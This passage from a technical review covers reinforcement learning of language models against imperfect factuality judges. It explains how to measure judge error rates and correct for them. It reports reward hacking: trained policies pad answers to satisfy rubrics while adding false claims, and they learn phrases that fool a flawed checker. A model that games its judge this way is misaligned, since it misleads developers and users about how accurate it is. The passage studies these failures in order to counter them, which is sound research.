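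Even with the strong judge, the model learned to write longer answers that met more of the rubrics' criteria but contained more false claims. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but when the same judges worked without rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. In the rubrics, 90% of the weight went to things an answer should include, and less than 4% to whether its statements were true.

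### Legal citations need two checks

None of these experiments tested legal claims, and medical error rates don't transfer to law. A legal fact-checker must check that a case exists and that it supports the point it is cited for. An ordinary program with access to a complete database could do the first check, and it would reject *Harker v. Lowe* without penalizing genuine cases.

The second check requires someone who can read the judgment and knows whether a later court overruled it. A language model may accept a real case just because it concerns the right subject. Mahmoud and colleagues found this kind of error in medicine and science, where 21% of the wrongly credited criteria matched the answer only in broad topic. Their finding suggests testing language-model judges of legal answers for the same error, but it doesn't show how often those judges would be wrong.

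### Better sources, judges and rubrics

Developers who can buy access to curated sources avoid the problem of closed documents, but restricting an oracle to high-quality evidence can leave it with no evidence on more claims. The clinical trials that Joseph and colleagues used are strong evidence but rarely addressed people's questions. Iqbal and colleagues let GPT-5.4 search the web and PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for up to five rounds. When it judged nearly every passage, its F1 score hardly changed, from 0.491 to 0.497.

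Another option is to supply the documents with each question, as Li and colleagues do in MARCH. But their reward also penalizes correct numbers that don't appear in the documents. This is reasonable for a tool that summarizes a patient's records, but it would be a poor way to train a model to answer from its own knowledge.

Domain training may help a judge recognize that a dose depends on kidney function, but it can't supply source documents that don't exist. The evidence that it helps is indirect so far. Iqbal and colleagues cite a study in which a splitting model adapted to medicine produced more valid claims than a general one. They also cite a benchmark of Chinese medical texts on which judges with stronger reasoning wrongly marked correct statements as false. A developer who trains a medical judge should therefore measure b as well as a.

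Expert knowledge can also go into the rubric. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, and those trained on rubrics written without them scored 32.0. But experts also tend to list what an answer should include, and even HealthBench's rubrics give only about 8% of their weight to verified correctness. A developer would need to add a separate penalty for false claims, which again requires a factuality oracle.

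### A verdict of "cannot be checked"

A third verdict lets the oracle avoid guessing, but the reward still has to do something with the claims that receive it. Suppose an answer has six supported claims, two refuted ones and four that the oracle can't check:

| Uncheckable claims count as | Score | Score after adding one more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False | 6/12 = 50% | 6/13 = 46% |
| True | 10/12 = 83% | 11/13 = 85% |
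| Nothing | 6/8 = 75% | 6/8 = 75% |

Counting claims as true when documents neither support nor contradict them encourages a model to pad its answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of its claims that no document contradicted. It produced true but less relevant statements, and its general quality score fell.

Leaving the claims out of the calculation removes that incentive, so the model can mention where Edith Marlow taught without losing reward. But it doesn't discourage the model from making up obscure facts, such as a school where she never taught. Replacing one of the refuted claims with an invention that nobody can check would raise the score to 6/7, or 86%, just as deleting it would.

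Discarding uncertain verdicts can make the remaining labels more accurate. Iqbal and colleagues let their judge with search abstain and discarded any verdict with a stated confidence below 90%. On the test set, F1 rose to 0.552, but the judge ruled on only 61% of the passages. The gain is uncertain because the full test set contained only about 60 false passages. The comparison score also came from a judge without search that ruled on all the passages, so some of the gain may come from dropping the hard ones.

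The German study showed that developers can't count on a judge to use the third verdict unprompted. They need a confidence cut-off or a rule that the judge gives no verdict without a relevant document. That rule would exclude most of the training data for claims like those from Reddit. The model's behavior on those claims would then depend on what it had learned from claims with better evidence. A model that also states its confidence would have learned to do so only on documented facts, and could be badly overconfident about the rest.

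## Measuring an oracle's errors and correcting for them

No one can tell from an oracle's verdicts alone which of them are wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for an oracle that accepts every true answer and some false ones. Suppose it accepts 780 of 1,000 claims. The verdicts, rewards and parameter updates would be identical whether all 780 were true or 60 of them were false, so no analysis of the training logs can tell the two cases apart, however many verdicts the oracle gives. The paper also proves that no adjustment based on the logs alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking fewer correct answers.

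Measuring the errors therefore takes gold labels, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of claims from the policy's own answers.
2. Have qualified people label them, using sources that the oracle doesn't search.
3. Estimate a and b separately for each language and field.
4. Correct the reported accuracy, the stated confidence or the reward.
5. Train the policy.
6. Draw a fresh sample from the trained policy and measure again.

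### Drawing and labelling the sample

Planting errors in correct answers saves the work of finding false ones. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) used this method to estimate error rates for two reward models that score maths answers, altering the numbers in half of the correct answers to 1,494 problems. One reward model accepted only 2.0% of the altered answers, but the rate in training could be higher because a policy's natural mistakes may be more plausible than a changed number. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training.

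The gold labels need checking too. Zhu and Kang found that eight of 20 maths answers marked wrong in an earlier dataset were right. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, and used a program and a GPT-5 judge to find more mislabelled answers. To test the judge, they checked 100 of its decisions by hand, added its mistakes to the prompt and drew a new 100. The last sample contained no errors, which puts the judge's true error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. This approach suits subjects on which a strong model is accurate. For an obscure person or a little-documented language, the strong model may have the same gaps as the oracle.

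### How many labels are enough

If an oracle accepts 30 of 100 false claims, the best estimate of a is 30%, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or 4.6 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that:

| False claims in the sample | 95% margin around an estimate of 30% |
| --- | --- |
| 25 | ±18 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 400 | ±4.5 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

Claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so these margins are too narrow unless the developer draws only one or two claims per answer.

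Annotators don't know in advance which claims are false, so if one in five is, they have to label about 500 to find 100 false ones. At the $7.50 a claim that the Japanese project paid, that comes to $3,750 for one field in one language, or about $56,000 for three fields in each of five languages. A large company can afford this but may not be able to find the annotators.

Labelling a larger share of the claims the oracle rejected saves work, because a higher proportion of them are false, but the developer then has to weight the results. The invented oracle from the first section accepts 780 of 1,000 claims, 60 of them false, and rejects 220, 140 of them false. If annotators label 100 accepted and 100 rejected claims, they should find about 8 false ones in the first group and 64 in the second. Dividing 8 by the total of 72 gives 11% for a, which is too low. Scaling each group back to its real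 size gives about 60 and 140 false claims, and the correct a of 30%.

### From pass rate to true accuracy

The pass rate is the share of claims that the oracle accepts. It mixes true claims that the oracle rightly accepts with false ones that it lets through:

pass rate = (1 − b) × accuracy + a × (1 − accuracy) = a + J × accuracy

Solving for accuracy gives

accuracy = (pass rate − a)/J

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges. With a = 0.30 and b = 0.10, a pass rate of 60% means 50% of the claims are true. With a = 0.50 and b = 0.20, the same pass rate means only 33% are true.

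The correction also magnifies uncertainty. If annotators have labelled F false claims and T true ones, and the oracle has judged n claims, the squared standard error of the corrected accuracy A is approximately

[P(1 − P)/n + (1 − A)² a(1 − a)/F + A² b(1 − b)/T]/J²

where P is the pass rate. Verdicts are cheap, so n can be very large and the first term nearly vanishes. The other two depend on the gold labels. Dividing by J² means that halving J roughly quadruples the number of labels needed for the same precision. The next table assumes 100 false and 100 true claims with gold labels, and a pass rate of 60%:

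| a | b | J | Corrected accuracy | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 50% | ±9 points |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 33% | ±23 points |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 50% | ±68 points |

The last row says nothing about the model, since a range that wide covers every possible accuracy.

Lee and colleagues simulated the first oracle with 1,000 test answers and 200 gold labels. Their 95% ranges contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every level of accuracy. Ranges based on the raw pass rate almost never did, except near 75%, where the oracle's two kinds of error cancel. They also suggest labelling about ten claims of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels. False claims should get more of the labels when they are common or when a is much higher than b, both of which are likely for obscure subjects.

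Those 200 labels could instead measure accuracy directly. If annotators labelled 200 random claims and found half of them true, the margin would be ±7 points, which is better than the ±9 from the corrected pass rate. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for an oracle with equal error rates, the correction is worth making only if J exceeds about 0.71, and even then only for models of middling accuracy. The best factual judges in an earlier section had a J of about 0.72 when given the right document. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tried on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. So a developer who only wants to know how accurate one model is should usually have people label its answers. Estimates of a and b are still useful for correcting confidence and rewards.

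One advantage for training is that the correction remains valid when the share of true claims changes, as long as a and b don't. To estimate hallucination rates in 30 languages, ul Islam and colleagues instead used a correction based on precision. They multiplied the share of text their detector flagged by its precision and divided by its recall. This method gives the right answer of 20% for the invented oracle, which flags 22% of claims with a precision of 64% and a recall of 70%. But precision falls when false claims become rarer, so a developer would have to measure it again after training even if the detector's error rates had stayed the same.

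### Recovering the probability behind a stated confidence

A model trained on an imperfect oracle learns to state c = a + Jp when a claim has probability p of being true, as an earlier section derived. Inverting this gives

p = (c − a)/J

A stated 42% becomes 20% with the first oracle, and a stated 84% becomes 90%.

Here too, the correction magnifies small errors more as J shrinks. If the model states confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, one step on the scale changes the corrected probability by 17 points when J is 0.60, 33 points when it is 0.30 and 100 points when it is 0.10. Errors in estimating a also affect the result. Suppose the true a is 0.30, but the estimate from 100 false claims is 0.21 or 0.39, the ends of its margin of error. The stated 42% is then corrected to 30% or 6% instead of 20%. With the weaker judge, a similar error can turn a 20% chance into 40% or minus 20%. A developer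 who gets a negative probability can at least tell that the estimates are wrong, or that one pair of error rates doesn't fit every kind of claim.

With enough gold labels for the policy's own claims, a developer can skip the formula, group the claims by stated confidence and count how many in each group are true. This method doesn't assume constant error rates, but it can't separate claims that the policy states with the same confidence. If the claims stated at 90% include both well-founded facts and misconceptions shared with the judge, the corrected number will be too low for the facts and too high for the misconceptions.

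### One calibration shared between two models

Because a and b describe the oracle, it seems reasonable to measure them once and use them for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go. The study compares two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates of its lead from two judges:

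| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected, one calibration for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Using one calibration for both models made the raw comparison worse and reversed their true order, with 95% ranges that excluded the correct answer. This happened because both judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Mistral Large, for example, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. With separate calibrations, the ranges no longer excluded the correct answer, but they were about 100 points wide.

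PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, degrades more gently. It starts from the share of true claims in a labelled random sample and adjusts for how typical that sample looks to the oracle:

accuracy = share true in the sample + w × (pass rate on all claims − pass rate in the sample)

The weight w shrinks towards 0 as J does, so with a poor oracle the method relies mostly on the human labels. With a = 0.30, b = 0.10 and half of all claims true, the best w is 0.625. If annotators find 50% of a sample true, and the oracle accepts 62% of that sample but 60% of all claims, the estimated share of true claims is 48.75%. With 200 labels, the margin of error is about ±5.5 points, compared with ±7 from the labels alone. However, every new model needs its own labels. Even PPI++ overstated Gemma's lead in biology, and when J is this low, Fiedler advises making weaker claims rather than searching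 for a better formula.

Fiedler also recommends reporting the difference in J between the two models, with its uncertainty. A difference clearly above or below zero rules out sharing a calibration, but sharing can still be unsafe when the difference is small. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the differences in J could have been due to chance, yet the shared calibration still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind the other model.

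The same problem arises when a developer compares a model before and after training, because training changes the answers the oracle judges. It also arises between languages, since an oracle calibrated on English claims may have quite different error rates on Yoruba claims.

### Why the training oracle can't be the only grader

As an earlier section showed, a policy can be perfectly calibrated to the oracle that trained it and still misjudge how likely its claims are to be true. Only labels from another source can reveal this, and a small number is enough. A policy trained with the weaker judge states 56% confidence in claims that are 20% likely to be true. If annotators checked 100 of these claims, they would find 20 true, give or take 8, rather than 56.

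Researchers seldom check automatic judges against human labels. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text from the main archive of language-processing research. Of the 61 that used an automatic judge to decide which answers were correct, 14 (23%) compared the judge with human labels.

They then tested what happens when the judge is wrong. Four small models answered 300 trivia questions, and people marked the answers. Ilia and Aziz ranked seven measures of confidence by AUROC, first with the human marks and then with automatic judges that ranged from exact text matching to GPT-5.4-mini. These are the average ranks that two groups of judges gave to the measures that were really best and worst on the TriviaQA questions:

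| Model | Best measure, good judges | Best measure, poor judges | Worst measure, good judges | Worst measure, poor judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B | 2.3 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 1.5 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 1.3 |

Good judges here have an F1 above 0.7, and poor judges have an F1 below 0.3. For Qwen 7B, with poor judges, the best measure ranked near the bottom and the worst near the top. For Llama 8B, the best measure was the model's own stated confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.92 with human marks. Even good judges lowered that AUROC by 0.11 on average, while they lowered the worst measure's by 0.07.

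If a judge's errors are unrelated to confidence, they pull every AUROC towards 0.5, and the highest ones fall most. The distance from 0.5 is multiplied by the share of accepted answers that are right, plus the share of rejected answers that are wrong, minus 1. For the invented oracle that factor is 0.92 + 0.64 − 1, or 0.56, so an AUROC of 0.92 would become 0.74 and one of 0.69 would become 0.61. The order of the measures could reverse only if the judge's errors were correlated with confidence, for example if it favoured short answers to which a measure also gave high scores.

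F1 therefore predicted the damage only roughly, and judges with nearly equal F1 produced quite different rankings. Ilia and Aziz conclude that researchers should validate a judge inside the evaluation they plan to run, by checking whether it ranks confidence measures as human labels do. Marking 100 answers per model and question set was enough to separate good judges from bad ones. One person marked most of the answers, and all of them were short, so long factual answers might need a larger sample.

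### Correcting the reward

The accuracy correction also works on single verdicts. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each reward r, which is 1 or 0, with

(r − a)/J

With a = 0.30 and b = 0.10, the reward is 1.17 for an accepted claim and −0.50 for a rejected one. The average reward is then 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, as with a perfect oracle.

The correction changes plain accuracy training less than it seems to. GRPO already removes a when it subtracts the group average, so the correction only multiplies the remaining differences by 1/J, which is equivalent to giving the KL term less weight. The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel the multiplication, so El Mansouri and colleagues instead divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had.

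They tested the method with random errors on grade-school maths problems, using the version of GRPO that doesn't divide:

| Model | a | b | Uncorrected | Corrected | Error-free rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 59.8% | 71.0% | 65.7% |

In the last row, the corrected run unexpectedly beat the run with no errors. The paper suggests that the correction also acts as regularization. Another possible cause is the lower relative weight on the KL term, which a developer could get by changing one setting, without estimating a or b. When real reward models replaced the random errors, the correction raised scores by up to 6.7 points in maths and 1.5 in programming. Gupta and Joshi list this study among those with important results that rest on a single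 run.

The correction should matter more for confidence and abstention, where the group average doesn't remove the oracle's bias. One reward for honest confidence, described in an earlier section, is 2cz − c², where c is the stated confidence and z is the oracle's label. Replacing z with (z − a)/J gives an average reward of 2cp − c², which is highest when c equals p, the claim's probability of being true. For a claim with a 20% chance of being true, stating 20% now earns 0.04 on average and stating 42% earns −0.01, so the honest report again earns more. The correction also makes rewards noisier, because with a = 0.55 and J = 0.10 the corrected label is either 4.5 or −5.5. El Mansouri and colleagues tested only accuracy, so they did not try the correction on confidence or abstention.

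All of this assumes the error rates are the same for every question. Zhu and Kang tested a related correction, which uses only the false-negative rate, on maths problems where half of the labels were the model's own wrong answers. They supplied the true error rates, so there was no estimation error, but the correction still did no better than ordinary GRPO. None of the five improved algorithms they tried came within 3 points of training on clean labels. On database queries with real annotation errors, models trained with the correction scored 5 to 16 points lower than models trained on repaired labels.

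For example, suppose J is 0.8 on four fifths of the questions and −0.4 on the other fifth, where the label matches the model's misconception. The average J is 0.56, so the correction multiplies every update by about 1.8, including those that push the model towards its misconception.

### Calibrating the judge before training

A developer can also use the gold labels to correct the judge's probabilities. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, did this with a 26-billion-parameter judge that returns the probability that an answer is correct. Both work at FuturixAI, which built the judge. They asked each question with the answer options in both orders, averaged the results, and fitted two numbers that stretch and shift the judge's probabilities to match gold labels. The labels covered 1,024 maths answers by four other models, and other tests suggested that about 100 would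 have been enough.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps, changing only the reward, and compared its accuracy on MATH-500:

| Reward | MATH-500 accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Same underlying model, ordinary readout | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge matched the answer key without access to it. On the policy's own answers during training, the judge's expected calibration error was 0.074, against 0.141 for the ordinary readout, which had received the same calibration labels. But the 1.3-point difference between the two trained models could be due to chance. Better calibration should help more when training a policy to state its confidence, but this experiment didn't test that.

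The calibration also depended on the mix of questions. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The model trained with the judge reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the one trained with the answer key, a difference that could also be due to chance. In programming, answers that the judge scored above 90% were right only 74% of the time. Refitting the calibration on 100 programming answers lowered the average calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

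Claims about obscure people resemble the hard problems, since most are false and the judge has little information about the people. A developer should therefore collect the calibration labels from these claims, even if labels for famous people are easier to get. A correction with two fitted numbers still can't fix a shared misconception, because it adjusts all claims with the same score in the same way.

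### Adding judges from other families

In Kohli's study, nine judges from seven companies amounted to only about two independent votes, and weighting them by accuracy barely helped. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, is more optimistic about large panels when gold labels are available. Li's method learns from labelled examples how far to trust each judge, combines the judges' votes into a probability and calibrates the result. It reverses the vote of a judge that is right only 30% of the time, which makes that judge as useful as one that is right 70% of the time.

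On four benchmarks where judges choose the better of two answers, the calibrated full panels gave better probabilities than the five most accurate judges alone. On RewardBench 2, with 174 judges, the full panel's log loss was 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the top five. The advantage remained after Li removed related judges. Without calibration, dropping weak judges sometimes worked better.

A log loss of 0.006 means near certainty about the right answer, which thin evidence rarely allows. Li also used half of each benchmark for calibration, and no developer would run 174 judges on every claim during training. The theory behind the error bound assumes that judges err independently, but Kohli's judges did not. A second judge from another model family is still a useful check on the first, but Gupta and Joshi found no test of judge aggregation inside reinforcement learning.

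### Using trusted labels during training

Trusted labels can also be used directly in training. Gupta and Joshi report on a version of Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments in which an exact checker periodically replaced the flawed one. When the exact checker was used every 10 steps, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required using it every 2 steps, and even then the policy kept producing the phrase that fooled the flawed checker.

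In factuality training, the trusted checker would be a person. The run in the first section needed 640,000 verdicts. Replacing a tenth of them with human labels would cost about $480,000 at the Japanese price, and replacing half would cost $2.4 million. Training would also have to wait for the labels at each step that used them.

Choosing carefully which answers to label reduces the number of labels needed. In a study described earlier, labeling a well-chosen 20% of problems prevented collapse. Moya and colleagues have people audit some of the answers the oracle accepted, then use those labels to adjust each update, making accepted errors less probable and correct answers more probable. In a test on a language model, the oracle's reward had been rising while correctness fell, and the audits reversed the fall. The method only works if the adjustment outweighs the pressure from the oracle's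 reward.

Labels can also repair a judge that a policy has learned to fool. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that retrained a judge on the phrases that had tricked it. Average false positives during training fell from 655 to 42 per run, and all eight collapses caused by false positives disappeared. A new search still found phrases that fooled the repaired judges 9% to 31% of the time.

The remedies compare as follows:

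| Remedy | What it needs | Where researchers tested it | Errors that match the model's misconceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected reward | Estimates of a and b | Small models on maths and programming | A related correction failed, even with the true rates |
| Calibrated judge | 100 to 1,000 gold labels and a strong judge | One small model on maths | Not tested |
| Several judge families | Gold labels to weight the votes | Evaluation benchmarks only | Doesn't remove errors that the families share |
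| Trusted labels in the loop | An exact checker or expert annotators | Arithmetic, maths and simplified learning problems | Repairing the wrong labels was the only remedy that worked |

None of these experiments trained a model on long factual answers, and Gupta and Joshi found no remedy that handled random, systematic and exploitable errors together. For a language with few annotators, the measurements may not rule out a J of zero. The developer then has no basis for a hallucination penalty in that language, and the labels are better used to measure the model directly.

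### Measuring again after training

Suppose the pass rate rises from 60% to 72% during training. With the starting values of a = 0.30 and b = 0.10, the corrected accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, so the raw figures appear to understate the improvement. But if a has drifted to 0.60 while b has stayed the same, the corrected accuracy is now (0.72 − 0.60)/0.30, or 40%, and training has made the model less accurate.

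The developer could resolve this by having annotators check a random sample of 200 claims from the trained model. They would find about 80 true, which puts accuracy at 40%, give or take 7 points, with no need to correct for the oracle's errors. From the other 120, they would find that the value of a had doubled. The developer could then return to an earlier version of the model, correct the oracle on the false claims it had accepted and resume training. If gold labels decide which version to keep, the final accuracy figure needs a new sample, because the chosen version will tend to have scored above its true accuracy on the old one by chance.
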